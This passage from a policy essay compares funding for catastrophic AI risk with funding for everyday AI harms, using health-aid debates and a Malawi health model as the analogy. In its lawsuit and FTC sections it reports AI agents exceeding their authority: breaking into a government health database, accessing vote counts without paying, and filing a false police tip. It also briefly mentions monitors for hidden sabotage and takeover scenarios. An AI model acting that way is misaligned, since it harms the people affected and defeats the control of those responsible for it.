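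Britain made a similar choice when it removed bias from its institute's remit and added child abuse images. Governments in both countries seem to rank everyday harms by political appeal, with harm to children at the top and discrimination near the bottom. This ranking is therefore a bigger threat to the work of an advocate for people wronged by a welfare algorithm than concern about extinction is.

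Officials who disagree about much else have also worked together to protect children. In December 2025 a bipartisan group of attorneys general, led in part by Matthew Platkin, then New Jersey's attorney general, wrote to AI companies to demand safer chatbots. William Tong, Connecticut's attorney general, said the letter represented the consensus of nearly every attorney general in the country.

### Consumer groups sue over catastrophe

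Platkin now represents four nonprofits that sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business on 12 November 2026. The nonprofits want a California court to stop the companies from developing or releasing new models. They are Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI. The Heat Initiative campaigns for children's safety online. In June 2025, Public Citizen joined the Consumer Federation of America (2025), the AI Now Institute and others in a complaint about chatbots that pose as therapists.

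The suit uses California's Unfair Competition Law, a general statute that people have long used against misleading advertising and other bad business practices. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with incidents of everyday harm in which AI agents acted without human control, including the false tip to the Philadelphia police, a break-in at an Australian government health database and access to Georgia's vote counts without paying the required fee. It then quotes company leaders on the chance of disaster and argues that firms that can't prevent these smaller incidents can't be trusted to prevent a catastrophe.

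Here people worried about catastrophe are using a general law, and no AI statute had to be written first. Defenders of targeted programmes usually describe the reverse, in which laws written for catastrophic risk help with everyday harms. A legislature that wants to prepare for unknown AI dangers may get more from a broad consumer law, and lawyers who know how to use it, than from a list of defined catastrophes.

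Winning the suit would do less for people suffering everyday harms, because an order against new models would leave today's chatbots in use, along with the much simpler software that sorts benefit claims. A win could still help them if the court's findings about poor safeguards proved useful in other cases. The suit is less than a month old, and the companies had not commented when the Associated Press first reported it.

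*Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs also say they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the dangers of advancing AI models. This is as direct a claim of crowding out as anyone in AI has made, and it comes from groups that also work on everyday harms. But they had a legal reason to make it. To sue under this law, an organisation must show that it lost money or property, and California's Supreme Court decided in 2023 that staff time diverted to a threat can count. The plaintiffs also blame the companies for this, not other campaigners. If the case goes ahead, they may have to show how many hours they moved and from which projects, which would be better evidence about crowding out than most surveys.

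### A consumer regulator examines safety incidents

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has applied general consumer law to the same incidents. It can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices, and most of its work concerns matters such as scams, false advertising and broken privacy promises. In the summer of 2026 it opened an inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI, which a spokesperson confirmed (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). News of the inquiry came one day after technology leaders signed an agreement at the White House to regulate themselves (Ruberry, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, 2026).

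On 14 October the FTC sent each company a document demand of more than 50 pages. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reported that the demands cover security incidents and safeguards, but also marketing materials and privacy policies. Twelve days later the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026).

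The mixture of documents the FTC demanded could make its inquiry useful to ordinary customers. If a company advertises its models as safe while its own records show them breaking into other people's systems, the FTC could treat that as deception, whether the danger is a catastrophe or the theft of a customer's data. Any settlement might then require better safeguards or more honest advertising across the company's products. On the day the FTC sent its demands, a group of state attorneys general made a related argument when they sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot.

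Federal demands for incident reports have also become broader than California's. After Anthropic disclosed that its models had misused government websites, President Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, co-chaired by FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, announced that all AI companies must immediately report incidents to the government and fix them. As Curi describes it, this requirement sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage, so it would probably cover the false police tip. But a requirement announced by an administration is easier to withdraw than a statute, and companies may dispute what counts as an "incident".

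The inquiry could also hurt other consumers, because lawyers reviewing Anthropic's security records have less time to pursue cases such as romance scams. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they protect children who use companion chatbots, and the same specialists may well be needed for both inquiries. Researchers could check for this effect by comparing the number and length of the FTC's other AI cases before and after the summer of 2026. They would have to allow for changes in the agency's total staff, which could slow every kind of case.

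## Should money go to the targeted programme, the general system or both?

A funder who accepts that some emergencies need separate preparation still has to decide how to divide money between that preparation and ordinary staff and supplies. In September 2026, researchers from Britain and Malawi published estimates of what each kind of spending would achieve in one country, with HIV, tuberculosis and malaria as the targeted diseases.

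### A model of Malawi's health system

In *System-wide investments generate health and enhance HIV, TB and malaria control*, Mangal, Mohan and colleagues (2026) simulated 100,000 people, each representing 147 Malawians, from 2010 to 2035. The simulated people fall ill, infect one another and go to clinics. Each appointment uses minutes of a nurse's or pharmacist's time and may need a drug the clinic doesn't have. If staff or the drug are unavailable, the patient has to come back or try a larger facility. Staff see emergencies first, then patients with HIV, tuberculosis or malaria, and everyone else last. A bigger HIV programme therefore leaves staff less time for a child with pneumonia.

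The researchers compared three ways of spending more from 2025 with keeping services at their 2024 level. The first expanded testing, treatment and prevention for the three diseases. The second strengthened the general system by letting staff numbers grow at their recent pace of about 4.9 percent a year until 2030 and by improving the supply of drugs and tests at local clinics. For each item, poorly stocked clinics would be brought up to the level of a clinic that did better than three-quarters of the others. The third option combined the first two.

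The table shows the results for 2025 to 2035. A lost healthy life year is a year lost to early death, or the equivalent in illness and disability.

| | Lost healthy life years averted | Deaths averted | Extra cost | Cost per healthy year gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease programmes | 4.98% | 5.32% | $706 million | $130 |
| General system | 11.40% | 8.12% | $367 million | $30 |
| Both | 15.03% | 13.29% | $1,076 million | $67 |

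Funding both the disease programmes and the general health system averts three times as much health loss as funding the disease programmes alone, at about half the cost per healthy year. Mangal and colleagues describe "strong synergies" between the two, but doing both averts 15.03 percent of the loss, less than the separate effects added together (16.38 percent). For deaths, the separate effects add up to 13.44 percent, almost the same as the combined result. Better-stocked clinics would have saved some of the same patients as the disease programmes.

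The combined option looks cost-effective mainly because it includes the general package. In the model, adding the general package to existing disease programmes costs roughly $34 per extra healthy year, while adding the disease programmes to an existing general package costs about $190.

The model also shows some crowding out. The disease programmes prevent about 136,800 deaths from the three diseases, but total deaths fall by only about 107,000, so deaths from other causes must rise by about 30,000. Some of these people would otherwise have died earlier of HIV or malaria. Others probably lost care because staff were busy. When the researchers expanded HIV services alone, the gain in healthy years was too small to distinguish from zero, which they attribute partly to displaced care. They warn that the model leaves out clinics run separately by charities, so it may overstate the damage.

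### Why the general system looks so cheap

Most of the general system's advantage comes from keeping drugs and tests in stock. Improving stocks alone costs $26 million and averts 7.9 percent of the loss, at about $3 per healthy year. Extra staff cost $112 per healthy year, which is not much less than the disease programmes cost.

The $3 figure covers the extra supplies and a proportional share of the cost of moving them. It leaves out any new warehouses or logistics systems that might be needed to get them to clinics. The estimates for all three options also omit programme management and outreach, and don't fully count extra equipment. Malawi still lacks reliable stocks, which suggests that they cost more than estimated.

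Mangal and colleagues repeated the calculation with an overhead of 138 percent, taken from an HIV project in Malawi, and the ranking stayed the same. But adding the same percentage to every option can't change their order. A harder test gives the disease programmes no overhead at all. The general system's missing costs would then have to reach about $1.25 billion, more than three times the cost the researchers counted, to cancel its lead. The general package therefore probably beats the disease package in Malawi, though not at $30 per healthy year.

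One targeted programme was still a better first purchase than investment in the general system. When the researchers split the packages into five parts and tried all 31 combinations, expanding tuberculosis services ranked first. It costs almost nothing in the model, because it saves about as much money elsewhere as it uses. Better stocks came next, then more staff, then malaria. The HIV expansion was not on the list, probably because about 90 percent of people with HIV in Malawi were already on treatment. Where clinics barely function, Mangal and colleagues expect disease programmes to remain a good investment for longer.

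### The case for earmarked money

In a model, money arrives and is spent as planned. Defenders of targeted programmes doubt that either would happen with untied money. The Center for Global Development argued this in 2007, and added that even a government free to choose how to spend the money would want some centrally run programmes with their own budgets, for instance to train staff and find patients when it takes on a new health problem.

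PEPFAR shows that support for a single cause can last. A Republican president started it, and both parties backed it for more than 20 years, according to Brookings' *The new “America First Global Health Strategy” could erode years of progress* (2026). Its contractors could expand quickly while national health services were weak, and reach people who may not have trusted a government clinic. Rahi and colleagues similarly say that targeted programmes in India worked despite a weak public system and reached neglected groups.

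Earmarked money is also easier to trace. The U.S. State Department's *America First Global Health Strategy* (2025) used PEPFAR's own records to criticise the programme for spending only about 40 percent of its budget on health workers and supplies. Few general health budgets would allow such a calculation.

Julia Walsh, who helped to start the argument in 1979, still gives priority to cheap, effective targeted programmes. In an interview in *“The Way We Were” Ken Warren’s Legacy and Modern Investments*, she calls the tension between the two approaches "overstated", because programmes that deliver drugs and vaccines also train workers and improve records. Her argument holds only if the training and records are useful for other care, which they mostly weren't in Mali.

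Targeted programmes can also offer funders measured results. *Assessing the health benefits of development interventions* accepts that these programmes are easier to fund, deliver and evaluate, but argues that this pushes funders towards technical fixes. Stoljar Gold (2025), in *Vertical dominance*, traces the problem to randomised trials. A researcher can easily give bed nets to 100 villages chosen at random and compare them with 100 others, but can't easily give half of a country a new drug supply system. Cost-effectiveness rankings often draw on trials, so they contain mostly targeted programmes, and funders who rely on them neglect general systems that might do more good.

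This is a good reason not to treat a lack of trials as a sign that general systems fail. But the lack of trials isn't evidence that they work better either, because an untested system may be worse than it looks. General care can be tested in trials, as the charity that entered randomly chosen Ugandan villages showed. Models such as Malawi's can partly make up for missing trials, but their results depend on what the researchers assume about staff and supplies.

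AI funders could easily develop the same bias, because the value of a well-staffed regulator appears over years and across many kinds of case.

Earmarks also stop money from moving to wherever it would do the most good. The Center for Global Development's *New AI Philanthropy Should Fund Country Health Partnerships, Not Just Interventions* imagines two clinics in a poor country. One offers the four best treatments for any disease and gains 117 healthy years per $1,000. The other offers the four best HIV treatments and gains 52. If a clinic with a free choice chooses well, it can't do worse than a restricted one, but defenders of earmarks doubt that governments will choose well. In response, the post recommends funding only governments that show commitment to health, and helping them set priorities.

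The post estimates that this would cost about $200 per healthy year and acknowledges that bed nets cost less. Its case therefore depends on benefits that continue after the donor leaves, which it does not estimate. Its author has long managed the priority-setting network whose approach the post recommends.

### What funders have changed

In December 2023, governments, donors and international organisations produced the Lusaka Agenda, a plan for reforming health aid in Africa. Its aims include replacing fragmented disease programmes with integrated care and relying less on donors (Chukwujekwu, 2025, *Lusaka Agenda*). Malawi wrote the principle "one plan, one budget, one report" into its national health strategy.

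Hakizinka and Djoko (2025) report in *Gavi, the GFF, and the Global Fund* that by September 2025 the Global Fund and Gavi were testing joint management units and aligned grant timetables in Malawi and four other countries. Hakizinka and Djoko warn that such efforts could create new parallel systems inside the health service. Although it supports the agenda, Think Global Health's *The Lusaka Agenda Shows the Power of Community Voices* acknowledges that governments and donors have yet to act on their shared commitments.

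The Global Fund has made delivering services through ordinary primary care one of six priorities for its next grants. But it has $12.68 billion against an estimated need of $18 billion. The Developing Country NGO Delegation's *Key Outcomes from the 55th Global Fund Board Meeting* (2026) reports that 61 disease programmes in 35 countries will get their last grants in this round. At the July meeting, several board members argued against spending more time on structural reform while the Fund's future was undecided.

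The United States has made bigger changes, at least to its contracts and budgets. In its 2025 strategy, the State Department criticised its own programmes for working in separate "silos". In Uganda alone it had 57 main contractors and more than 300 subcontractors. The department promised a single plan for laboratories and data across diseases, and five-year agreements under which recipient governments would gradually take over the cost of drugs and front-line workers.

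By summer 2026 the department had signed more than 30 agreements, which on average cut American health funding by 58 percent from its 2024 level. The Center for Global Development's *Where the Trump Administration’s Global Health Agreements Stand* reports that none was yet operating and that officials acknowledged few countries would soon receive money through their own budgets. In early November, KFF's *America First MOU Bilateral Global Health Agreements* (2026) still described implementation as due later in the year. The government had meanwhile ended most contracts with its previous partners, according to Brookings. It therefore dismantled much of the old arrangement before the new one was working.

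The money also remains tied to particular diseases, so the United States has changed who runs its programmes more than what they are for. Well over two-thirds of the money in Kenya, Uganda and Mozambique is for HIV, according to the University of Washington's *Despite calls for integration, vertical programs and NGOs continue to dominate*. That isn't necessarily a failure, because people with HIV need lifelong drugs that somebody has to pay for.

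We can't use the Malawi model to predict whether these agreements will work, because it compares ways of adding money, and the United States is trying to combine services while cutting its spending by more than half.

### Can crowding out be justified?

Suppose that a programme against catastrophic AI risk does weaken work on everyday harms. Its defenders could still argue that the loss is worth accepting. Their argument needs four premises:

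1. A catastrophe would be so bad, and is likely enough, that even a small cut in its probability is worth a great deal.
2. The programme makes such a cut.
3. The same money spent on general AI safety capacity would reduce the risk less.
4. The programme can't achieve the same cut with less crowding out.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) found that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year was justified in most of the cases he modelled, even if future generations count for nothing. In the United States that would be around $300 billion a year, or about 300 times what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. Jones starts from the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States in effect gave up about 4 percent of its GDP to deal with a risk of death of about 0.3 percent. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so removing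 a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. If that risk is spread over 20 years, removing it could justify spending 5 percent of GDP a year, depending on how well the spending works.

These calculations rely on a probability that nobody can observe, as Müller and Spielkamp objected. Someone who puts the risk at one in a million rather than one in a hundred would get a result 10,000 times smaller.

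The philosopher David Thorstad has a different objection, aimed at people who do count future generations. According to Harris's *Summary* of his work, he opposes the claim that making extinction slightly less likely matters far more than tackling poverty or disease. He points out that a high risk of extinction, if it continues, makes the future short. If every century carried a 20 percent chance of extinction, humanity would survive four centuries on average. Removing this century's risk completely would raise that to five, which is a valuable gain but far less than billions of years.

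*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, argues that the long-run risk may be much lower than such examples assume, and that it would be overconfident to rule out a very long future. If the risk were 20 percent this century but only 2 percent in each later one, removing this century's risk would add ten centuries instead of one. This dispute hardly affects Jones's case, which can be made by counting only people already alive.

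A large danger justifies a programme only if the programme reduces that danger. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates that society should give up at least 10 percent of its consumption every year to avoid a catastrophe with a probability of around 1 percent. But this figure assumes that the spending would eliminate the risk, which nobody knows how to do. To conclude that society spends far too little on AI safety, we would also need evidence that more money would help.

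Defenders can reply that the programme needs to help only a little. Suppose it does $100 million of damage to work on everyday harms. At $10 million a life, the lives of all Americans are worth about $3,400 trillion, so the programme would break even if it cut the chance of their all dying by one in 34 million. But nobody can tell a cut of that size from no effect, or from a slight increase, which could happen if the research also helped developers build more dangerous systems. The same reasoning would justify almost any programme aimed at a frightening enough threat. A funder should therefore ask for a plausible account of how the work prevents a catastrophe, and for some intermediate result that could prove the account wrong, such as whether a new monitor catches hidden sabotage in tests.

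Some critics think general work would make most targeted work unnecessary. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* sets out their argument that AI can cause an existential catastrophe only through human weaknesses, so reducing those weaknesses reduces the risk. They add that we already have other reasons to reduce them, so there is little need to spend much on scenarios such as an AI takeover. The paper describes this last step as open to debate.

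That step is weak, because general work can reduce a danger without reducing it enough. In the Malawi model, the general package prevents many tuberculosis deaths, yet adding the tuberculosis programme raises the total loss averted from 11.4 to 14.2 percent, for only about $13 million more. A better-run company might be less likely to release a dangerous model, but someone would still have to work out how to detect deception in a model.

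When general safety capacity also helps prevent catastrophe, a targeted programme that weakens it partly defeats its own purpose. For example, if an alignment laboratory hires the only person at a regulator who can inspect an AI developer, both catastrophic and more ordinary harms become harder to catch.

Even if all this favours the programme, people dealing with everyday harms shouldn't necessarily have to pay for it. If preventing a catastrophe is worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year, as Jones's figures suggest, governments can afford to prepare for it without cutting a consumer regulator's budget. That makes crowding out money hard to defend, though crowding out staff is easier to defend because extra funding can't produce experienced research directors within months.

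Moving staff to a targeted programme can also be unfair. A family wrongly accused of benefit fraud may lose the only investigator who understood the algorithm, in return for a tiny reduction in a risk that everyone shares. Even if the total benefits exceed the costs, that family may still have a complaint. The cost-benefit argument can justify a limited and temporary loss of scarce staff, but not a loss that the programme could have avoided cheaply, for example by paying to train the investigator's successor.

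### Design choices for AI funders

AI programmes already do some of their hiring from outside. MATS recruits students and people from other professions, and the AI Security Institute hires from abroad, much as charities in Lesotho brought nurses out of retirement. This works less well for senior posts. For those, a funder could ask a grantee to give a small regulator several months' notice before hiring one of its specialists, and could pay for a replacement to work alongside the specialist. There seems to be no public example of an AI funder doing this.

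Paying for shared functions has a mixed record in AI. Anybody can use the AI Security Institute's testing software, Inspect, but California has only planned its public computing cluster. In the Malawi model, the biggest gains came from drugs that any patient could get at a local clinic, so a shared resource should be judged by whether it reaches the people who need it. A funder could pay a consumer regulator's staff to adapt Inspect to their own cases. It could also count a tool as shared only after an outside body had used it, which would avoid the empty labels that critics of "health system strengthening" complained about.

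Shared incident reporting is less advanced in AI. California's laws split reports between two offices, and the broader federal demand has no statutory basis. Under a system like Malawi's "one report", a developer could fill in one form that serves all agencies and covers ordinary harm as well as danger to life.

AI funders seem to have tried planned handover less than the other options. Some grants have an end date, such as Redwood Research's two-year grant, but there is no obvious public case of an AI funder arranging in advance for a government to take over the staff it pays for. Health funders have learned to do this partly from their mistakes. The Global Fund now tells countries when its support will end. The Developing Country NGO Delegation reports that in July 2026 the Fund's board also agreed to let countries that have left its programmes keep buying drugs through its bulk-purchasing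 system, with advance finance for those that can't pay up front.

The American agreements show how the terms of a handover can cause problems. According to the Center for Global Development, the published agreements require a country to meet every target each year to receive full payment, even though a war or an epidemic could make some targets impossible to meet. They also often fix the government's share in dollars, according to Brookings, which makes it harder to pay if the local currency falls. The poorest countries got easier terms. Malawi, for example, will pay for less than a quarter of its package, according to Think Global Health's *Tracking the America First Bilateral Health Agreements*.

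An AI foundation that wanted to strengthen a data protection authority could pay for five technical staff in full for two years, then reduce its share over the next four as the authority moved them onto its own payroll. The foundation would need the finance ministry's agreement before hiring anyone, since the ministry would later have to fund the posts. If the foundation closed its own testing programme, it could keep the software and test questions available to the authority, as the Global Fund plans to do with its purchasing system.
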